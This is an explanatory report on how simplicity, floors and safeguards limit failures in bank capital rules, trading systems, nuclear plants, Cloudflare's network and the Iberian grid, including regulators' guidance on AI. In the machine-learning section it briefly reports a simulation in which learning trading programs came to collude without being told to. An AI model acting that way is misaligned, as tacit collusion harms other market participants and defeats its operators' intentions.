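Setting a simple floor on the default probability fixed much of the problem. The Basel II rules did not let banks assume a probability below 0.03%, but Aikman and colleagues had removed this limit to test the models alone. Restoring it clearly helped for the safer grades. They also tried a floor equal to half of each grade's long-run default rate. With that floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated AA to B, and banks generally needed less capital than under the standardised rule. The model with this floor therefore did better on those loans than either the model alone or the fixed weights.

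The simulation tested only how each rule divided capital between loans. It left out attempts by banks to manipulate their models, which would have counted against the model-based rule, and shifts towards riskier loans, which would have counted against the fixed weights. Aikman and colleagues stress that Basel I left banks dangerously short of capital overall.

### Which banks failed

Aikman and colleagues also studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. They had 11 indicators from the end of 2006. For each one, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors and scored it by

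0.5 × (share of survivors wrongly flagged − share of failures correctly flagged)

A perfect indicator scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0.

| Indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | −0.20 |
| Leverage ratio using the bank's stock-market value | −0.20 |
| Amount borrowed from financial markets and institutions | −0.20 |
| Loans divided by deposits | −0.17 |
| Basel I risk-weighted capital ratio | −0.11 |
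| Net stable funding ratio (compares weighted funding with weighted assets) | −0.07 |

They then built a short decision tree from four indicators:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank as vulnerable.
2. If not, is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. If not, has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from markets and institutions? If so, pass it.
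4. If not, are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it. Otherwise pass it.

The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also 50% of those that survived. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because of its 1.7% leverage ratio. A regression might have let UBS's healthier figures offset that ratio. The tree did not flag the American bank Wachovia, which passed at the last question but had lent heavily to risky mortgage borrowers. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, which is slightly better than the tree if missed failures and false alarms matter equally. Trees and regressions performed about equally well on banks that had not been used to fit them.

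These results are weaker evidence against banks' own models than they first appear. Bailey notes in *The capital adequacy of banks* that few banks had adopted Basel II when the crisis began. The 2006 risk-weighted ratios, which did badly in both studies of large banks, therefore came mostly from the fixed weights in Basel I's 30-page rulebook, although banks could already use models for the assets they traded. The evidence against model-based credit rules comes from the simulation.

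### The case for keeping risk weights

If a leverage ratio is the only capital rule, a bank needs the same capital for £100 of government bonds as for £100 of speculative loans. A VoxEU article compares this to building every seawall in the world to the same height. A bank could exploit such a rule without any financial ingenuity, just by making riskier loans. The article recommends much higher capital requirements that still vary with risk, with the leverage ratio used only as a warning sign for supervisors.

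A leverage ratio also depends on judgements that are easy to overlook. Money and Banking's *Capital regulation* gives the example of Deutsche Bank in 2009, whose capital was 2% of its assets under international accounting standards and 4% under American ones, mainly because the two standards counted derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) differently. Regulators must also decide how to count a loan that a bank has promised but not yet made.

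Money and Banking reports that when regulators gave banks the same imaginary portfolios, their risk-weighted results differed by up to 50%. It favours using both a risk-weighted rule and a leverage ratio, since each limits a weakness of the other. If a bank's model gives its mortgages a weight of 5%, as some in Europe did, the risk-weighted rule requires only £0.40 of capital for £100 of mortgages, and a 3% leverage ratio raises this to £3. For £100 of loans with a weight of 150%, the risk-weighted rule requires £12, and the bank must hold that much even though the leverage ratio alone would require only £3.

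Regulators have mostly followed this approach. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which drafts the accords, agreed on a floor for banks that use their own models. Such a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give £100 billion and the bank's models give £50 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. The floor lets a bank use a complex model but limits the harm from the model's mistakes, as engineers' safeguards do for learned controllers.

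The United States has begun to rely less on the leverage ratio. In November 2025, regulators relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banking groups, effective April 2026. They replaced a flat addition of two percentage points with half of a surcharge that varies with each group's importance to the financial system. Regulators argued that when the leverage ratio is the strictest rule a bank faces, it discourages safe business such as trading government bonds. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected that the change would greatly reduce capital in the groups' main banking subsidiaries.

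Others have tried to simplify the rules without lowering standards. In December 2025, the European Central Bank proposed merging the capital buffers into two and cutting the leverage rule from four parts to two. Britain plans a simpler regime for small domestic banks from January 2027. Regulators can simplify a rule without reducing the capital it requires, but lobbying for simpler rules can easily become lobbying for weaker ones.

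### The Flash Crash

The economist John Kay applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to finance. When snow blocked a French motorway, his parcel arrived two days late but nothing else went wrong, because the delivery network had enough slack. Kay wants finance to withstand disruption in the same way, with shorter, simpler chains of firms between savers and borrowers and enough capital at each link to absorb losses. Automated trading has developed in the opposite direction, with programs that react to one another in fractions of a second.

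On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main stock regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the regulator of futures markets published a joint report that September. It describes these events:

1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
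2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.
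4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The price of the contracts then began to recover.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so fast. With few real offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, before recovering most of the loss. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

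The selling program was simple, and anyone could have predicted how much it would sell at a given volume. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, it would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900. Its designers apparently did not allow for other programs raising the volume without adding lasting buyers. Simplicity in one component did not help when that component depended closely on others.

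The program's share of the blame is disputed. The futures exchange said that the program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

The five-second pause worked by loosening the coupling between programs, and regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. But on 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares.

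### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, nearly went bankrupt on 1 August 2012 because of old code. The following account comes from the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm.

1. Knight's order router, which split large orders into small ones, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told the router when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.
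2. In 2012, programmers added a new function to the router and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
4. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. When trading began, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after it should have stopped.
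6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, so Power Peg began running on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and another trading firm took it over the following year.

This is one of the clearest cases for premise 3, since Knight would have lost nothing by deleting Power Peg. A check by a second technician might also have caught the installation mistake and prevented the loss without any change to the software. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit on positions, but no automatic control enforced it. That simple control would have contained the loss. Instead, Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15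 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

### Machine learning in lending and trading

Lenders now use machine learning to predict defaults and detect fraud, and traders use it to forecast prices and time their orders. In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of financial firms said they used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially. A third of the uses relied on products from outside suppliers, which helps explain why many firms didn't fully understand them.

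Readable models can do well in lending, where the data usually come as tables. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain predictions about home-equity loans. A team led by Cynthia Rudin entered a model that people could read directly and reported that it was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried. But *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that machine learning predicted American mortgage defaults somewhat better than a standard regression, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the switch. American law also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision.

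Requiring simple models may not be the best way to protect borrowers. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) mathematically models a regulator whose aims differ somewhat from a lender's. In their analysis, if the difference is small and the best prediction is complicated enough, limiting the lender to fully transparent formulas wastes useful information. It is then better to let the lender use a complex model and audit it for the particular harm that worries the regulator, such as a racial disparity, which an explanation of the model's average behaviour may miss. This argument assumes that the regulator knows which harm to look for.

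Lenders that all buy the same model may underestimate their losses at the same time, just as driverless cars with the same software can all fail at once. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time might miss this risk.

In August 2007, many investment funds that used statistical formulas to choose shares suffered large losses within a few days. Khandani and Lo, who studied the episode, think that one or more funds sold quickly to raise cash, which lowered the prices of shares held by other funds with similar formulas and forced those funds to sell too.

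Evidence about newer AI is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic trading experiment with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information, though they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. The experiment tested whether traders copy one another, so it is less informative about traders who act alike because they use the same model. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading programs that learned by trial and error came to earn the profits of a cartel without communicating or being told to collude.

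### What supervisors ask

From 2011, American bank supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for independent experts to challenge a bank's models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 crisis, when banks' models had underestimated how many investments would lose value together.

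In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It would probably not cover a bank's version of Knight's order router or an AI agent that traded shares.

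The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. A contributor to American Banker agrees that the old guidance, SR 11-7, fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent checker, but AI agents pass work to one another, so a mistake can spread through several of them before anyone notices.

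The agencies said they would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Meanwhile, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk levels for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

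In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a presidential order. Under the framework, systems are ranked by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee them, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Knight's losses support this view. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is only one factor a bank may consider, and the framework creates no new requirements. Britain gives complexity more weight. Under principles in force there since May 2024, banks should rank models by complexity as well as importance, and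 consider how interpretable they are.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are also asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they use Chinese-developed AI. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

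The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, has addressed explainability most directly. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at its Financial Stability Institute warn that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They suggest letting banks use hard-to-explain models if these perform better and adequate safeguards are in place. For capital calculations, they suggest restricting complex models to certain kinds of risk or setting a minimum for their results.

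A floor works well for capital requirements because the model produces a single number and regulators know the danger is that it will be too low. An AI agent that makes payments or trades can go wrong in many more ways, so a bank has to limit what the agent can do, for example with a software-enforced cap on the size of its positions.

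## Power, nuclear and internet infrastructure

Nuclear engineers have worked under enforced limits on software for decades, and the American nuclear regulator explicitly mentions simplicity in its guidance. Electricity grids and internet networks have grown with less restraint, and each had a major failure in 2025.

### Simplicity in nuclear regulation

A nuclear plant has control systems, which run it from day to day, and protection systems, which shut the reactor down if a measurement leaves its safe range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews both but is much stricter about protection systems.

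In 2013, the NRC proposed a review standard for mPower, a small reactor being developed by Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the Three Mile Island reactors. NRC's *mPower Design-Specific Review Standard (DSRS)* (2013) lists a five-page appendix on simplicity among its documents. According to NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*, a 2021 guide for newer types of reactor also lists simplicity, as a "supporting attribute" alongside quality.

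NRC's *Design-Specific Review Standard for mPower iPWR Design* names four fundamental principles: independence, redundancy, predictability and repeatability, and diversity combined with defence in depth (several different layers of protection). Simplicity is not among them. Applicants must give enough detail to demonstrate that their hardware and software follow these principles. They must also describe what each safety system is for, completely, accurately and unambiguously, and in enough detail for reviewers to verify. In effect, applicants have to make the system comprehensible to an assessor, however many parts it has.

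The binding federal design criteria require some of what simplicity is meant to achieve, though they don't mention it. No single failure may disable the protection system, and a loss of power must leave it in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. Designers must also keep the protection and control systems separate enough that, if something they share fails, the remaining equipment still meets all the requirements for protection.

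A reactor's control and protection systems are separate because one fault could otherwise cause an emergency and disable the defence against it. Suppose both systems rely on a single thermometer that sticks at a low reading. The reactor would seem too cool, so the control system would raise the power and the protection system would do nothing.

The NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, part of its safety evaluation of the NuScale small reactor, describes how one company met these criteria. The protection system runs on chips configured for the task, and the ordinary control systems run on a different platform. Data flow from protection to control through one-way links. Operators can send commands in the other direction for maintenance and testing, but only through dedicated wiring. The protection system does not act on these commands unless it has received a separate enabling signal. The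 American rule permits limited connections like these, provided they do not significantly impair safety.

The NuScale reactor has four separate groups of sensors and electronics that can signal an emergency, and it shuts down if at least two of them do. Suppose the groups fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing an emergency and a 1% chance of wrongly signalling one at a given moment.

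| Rule for shutting down | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One group on its own | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four groups | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| Any two of four groups | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

The two-of-four rule needs four times the equipment of a single group, plus a voting circuit, but it makes both kinds of error much rarer. The NRC therefore accepts a good deal of extra complexity where it protects the plant, as long as the groups are independent.

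Independence is harder to check in digital equipment. *RIL-1101*, an NRC research paper, explains that a reviewer of an older plant could see most connections because they were wires and pipes. Connections between programs are less obvious, and unnoticed ones can undermine redundancy. The mPower standard therefore includes an appendix on hazard analysis, in which the NRC asks how systems might interact to produce unwanted behaviour. The analysis covers cases that a list of component failures could miss, like the Mars Polar Lander.

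The NuScale review also suggests how regulators can treat familiar components, a question Sheard's team left open. The NRC had already approved the general design of the protection equipment, which saved work, but each new application still had to be checked on 65 items.

Designers sometimes add complexity to avoid an unnecessary safety action. NuScale's emergency cooling valves need electricity to stay closed, so a complete loss of power opens them. If the plant loses its normal supply, the reactor shuts down, but batteries hold the valves closed for up to 24 hours to give staff time to restore power. The valves open sooner if conditions in the reactor require it. This design adds timers and batteries, but if those parts fail, the valves still open, which is their safe position.

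Simplifying a reactor can also simplify its safety electronics. GE Vernova says the simple design of its BWRX-300 reactor limits the support its most important safety electronics need. This is the manufacturer's description, but the reasoning fits Ashby's law, under which a plant with fewer dangerous disturbances needs fewer responses.

A learned component would have trouble meeting the NRC's standard because nobody can state in advance, completely and unambiguously, how it will respond to every input. A temperature limit, by contrast, is easy to state and check. The problem remains even when a neural network's weights are fixed and it can give the same answer every time it receives the same input.

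### Removing functions that attackers could use

The NRC's separation rules deal mainly with faults, but fewer connections also leave fewer routes for an attacker. In *cyber-informed engineering*, which the Idaho National Laboratory set out in 2015, engineers consider attacks when designing the plant itself. They start with the worst consequences of an attack, then change the equipment to prevent or limit them, rather than relying only on security software added later.

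NTI's *Reducing the Cyber Threat to Digital Systems* calls design simplification one of the more promising parts of this approach. A designer includes only the functions the plant needs, establishes how the equipment will respond to every possible input, and makes it fail safely in a way no one can change through a computer.

A pump controller with ten optional functions, such as remote access and a built-in web page, has 1,024 possible configurations if each function can be on or off. If the plant needs only four of the functions, removing the other six leaves 16 configurations to test, and an attacker can't exploit the removed code. Switching the six off protects less, because someone may switch them on again. At Knight Capital, a reused setting restarted a trading function that had been out of use for nine years.

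NTI gives two other reasons why complexity helps attackers. A complicated network produces so much routine traffic that an intruder can hide in it. Defenders also have to know something about every technology in the plant, while an attacker can specialise in one controller. Modern nuclear plants have tens of thousands of connected devices, and often no single person or organisation fully understands them all.

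Plant owners added those devices because digital controllers reduced wiring, labour and cabinet space, made processes quicker to change, and could diagnose their own faults. Disconnecting a pump from the network might close a route for an attacker but also prevent engineers from seeing the vibration that would have warned them of a worn bearing. A one-way link keeps most of the connection's benefit by letting measurements leave the plant while blocking incoming commands. But the manufacturer can then no longer repair the software remotely, so someone has to travel to the site, and security fixes may arrive later.

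Simplification can't remove a function that the plant needs, even if attackers can misuse it. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed, which a centrifuge controller must be able to set. A physical limit on speed would be more useful against that kind of attack than a controller with fewer functions.

NTI's paper recommends reducing complexity in proportion to the possible consequences, which is close to the justification view. The case for simplifying is therefore strongest for equipment that could cause a radioactive release, and much weaker for a nuclear plant's office computers. The paper does not measure how much simplification reduces successful attacks. It leaves open how to measure that, how far designers should go, and how simplification would affect cost, training and performance.

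### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks on them. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites got error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a learned model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file listing its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to make this estimate. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

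1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions on a database, partly to improve security. The change let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables as well as the main ones.
2. The program that built the feature file asked the database for a list of columns but did not specify which set of tables it wanted. It now received duplicates, and the file more than doubled in size.
3. The model used about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's servers had reserved memory for up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit. The newer version of the software had no way to handle the error and crashed.
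4. The database change was spreading gradually, so at first some of the files were good and others bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence.
5. At 14:24, engineers stopped the creation of new files. By 14:30 they had sent out an old one, and most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

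The older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while customers whose rules did not use it noticed nothing.

The crash came from faults in the program that prepared the learned model's input and in the software that loaded it, not from a bad prediction by the model. A second outage, on 5 December, supports this reading. It began with a change to a security tool, and Cloudflare (2026) traces it to ordinary code that tried to use an object that did not exist. It affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. In both cases, engineers had sent a change to the whole network within seconds, and the code relied on its input being valid.

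The model contributed indirectly because it needed frequent new data. But a hand-written list of suspicious traits would also need frequent updates to keep up with attackers, and a bad update could crash the same software.

A simpler design could have helped in several ways. The smallest change, naming the right set of tables in the database query, would have prevented the November outage but not the December one. Removing the bot detector would also have prevented the November outage, but customers wanted that service. The best option was probably to make the rest of the network depend less on the detector, so that a request could go through without a score.

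Cloudflare largely chose that option. By May 2026, it had changed the software to reject an unreadable file and keep using the previous one, or to let traffic through unscored if there is no previous file. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and the system checks them automatically and restores the old version if something goes wrong. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

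These repairs added parts but removed a dangerous dependency, so by the definition used here they made the system simpler in the respect that mattered most. But letting traffic through unscored admits some bots, and gradual updates give attackers more time. If Cloudflare still produced a file every five minutes and each took half an hour to spread, six versions would be rolling out at once.

The 200-feature limit was a simple safeguard that kept one module from using too much memory. It correctly detected the oversized file, but the newer software had no safe way to respond, whereas a Simplex design would have had a backup ready.

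Some of Cloudflare's recovery tools also depended on the network they were meant to repair. Most users could not log in to its control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Customers had similar problems, and Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to answer, including who approved emergency changes during the outage and whether temporary workarounds have become permanent.

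### Hidden dependencies in learned systems

Engineers at Google had described this kind of problem ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015). They pointed out that the learning code is usually a small part of a working system. Most of the rest collects data, checks it, moves it between programs and serves the results. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code".

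Dependencies on data are particularly easy to miss. Standard tools can usually find where one program calls another, but the engineer who maintains a database column may not know that a model uses it. Cloudflare's engineers changed permissions for sensible reasons, and the change affected a different product. Sculley and colleagues suggested giving the model a fixed, numbered copy of its input and replacing that copy only after checking the new version. However, the copy goes out of date, which is a serious problem for a bot detector.

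They also argued that a model mixes its inputs, so that "changing anything changes everything". For example, suppose a model predicts a pump's temperature rise by doubling one sensor reading. Someone adds a copy of that reading under another name and retrains the model, which now adds the two readings, each with a weight of 1. Its predictions stay the same. A year later, an engineer deletes the duplicate, so the model receives a zero in its place and every prediction is half what it should be.

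Under Premise 3, engineers should remove what a system does not need. An unused function in ordinary software is often safe to delete, but an input to a learned system may affect the result even if it looks redundant, so engineers have to retrain and retest the model after removing it. Removing unneeded parts is still worthwhile, but it takes more work than one would expect from the block diagram.

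### Electricity grids and the Iberian blackout

Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, and they use learned models mostly to forecast both. Britain's operator, for example, has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output from satellite images. A forecast can be wrong without causing a blackout, because operators keep spare capacity. If they forecast demand of 25,000 megawatts (MW) and actual demand is 2% higher, they need an extra 500 MW, and a reserve of 1,000 MW covers it whatever caused the error.

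Learned control is riskier because there may be no time to correct a mistake. The French grid operator, RTE, has organised competitions in which trained agents reroute electricity in a simulated network. Some manufacturers build models into their equipment to predict changes in grid frequency, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners.

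On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. An investigation by 49 experts, published by the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), attributed the blackout to "many interacting factors". The main factors it identified did not include a learned model.

The immediate problem in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was high voltage. Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the following sequence.

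1. Power on the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range.
2. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Staff had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's capacity was in use.
3. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, high voltage and related faults disconnected about 2,010 MW of generation in south-west Spain, in three main steps. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them.
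4. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Automatic defences disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand, but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it also tends to raise the voltage.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 looks like one of Perrow's normal accidents, with tight coupling and a sequence of events that almost nobody could follow in time. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was also the first blackout in continental Europe's connected grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose. A model trained on past European blackouts would have had no example of such a sequence to learn from.

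But several of the causes were ordinary, fixable shortcomings. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. In June 2025, the Spanish government's inquiry criticised the grid operator for scheduling too little voltage control and the power companies for not providing the control required of them.

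A simple rule made matters worse by requiring many renewable generators to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 200 units of reactive power while producing 1,000 MW absorbs only 120 when its output drops to 600 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Each generator is easy to predict, but many of them together can destabilise the grid, much as the simple selling program destabilised the market in the Flash Crash.

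The investigators' recommendations would therefore add complexity in places, for example by having more generators respond to the voltage around them. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's reliance on renewable energy became a political issue after the blackout. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Both the generators' simple rule and the slow manual switching support that view. The grid needed more responses to voltage, and operators needed to better understand how the existing ones would combine.

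### AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance on using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.

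The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable or invent information. They don't ban all machine learning. Small predictive models already run on some controllers, for example to detect unusual readings. The agencies mainly want people to approve important actions, and they doubt that current methods of explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

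The agencies' main example is a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. This use is fairly safe, since the model only reads data and recommends maintenance. But the agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generators will fail within 30 days, and the model flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy ones. Only nine of the about 59 flagged generators, or 15%, will fail. Staff who inspect dozens of healthy machines may start to ignore the warnings.

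Where AI affects a physical process, the agencies want a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and plan how to bypass it. They should also be able to turn off AI features that suppliers build into their equipment.

Manual fallback only works if people have enough time and skill. In the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France. That is too little time for a person to take over from a failed controller, so a conventional automatic system would have had to do it. For slower processes, the agencies share Bainbridge's concern that staff will lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. This also addresses Danzig's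 objection that a person who sees only the computer's display can't catch its mistakes.

The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act permits such AI but requires testing, human oversight and robustness, and suggests backup plans as one way to make systems robust. Its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the Act would probably not treat a bot detector like Cloudflare's as high-risk, even though a fault in that detector's data file took down much of Cloudflare's network.
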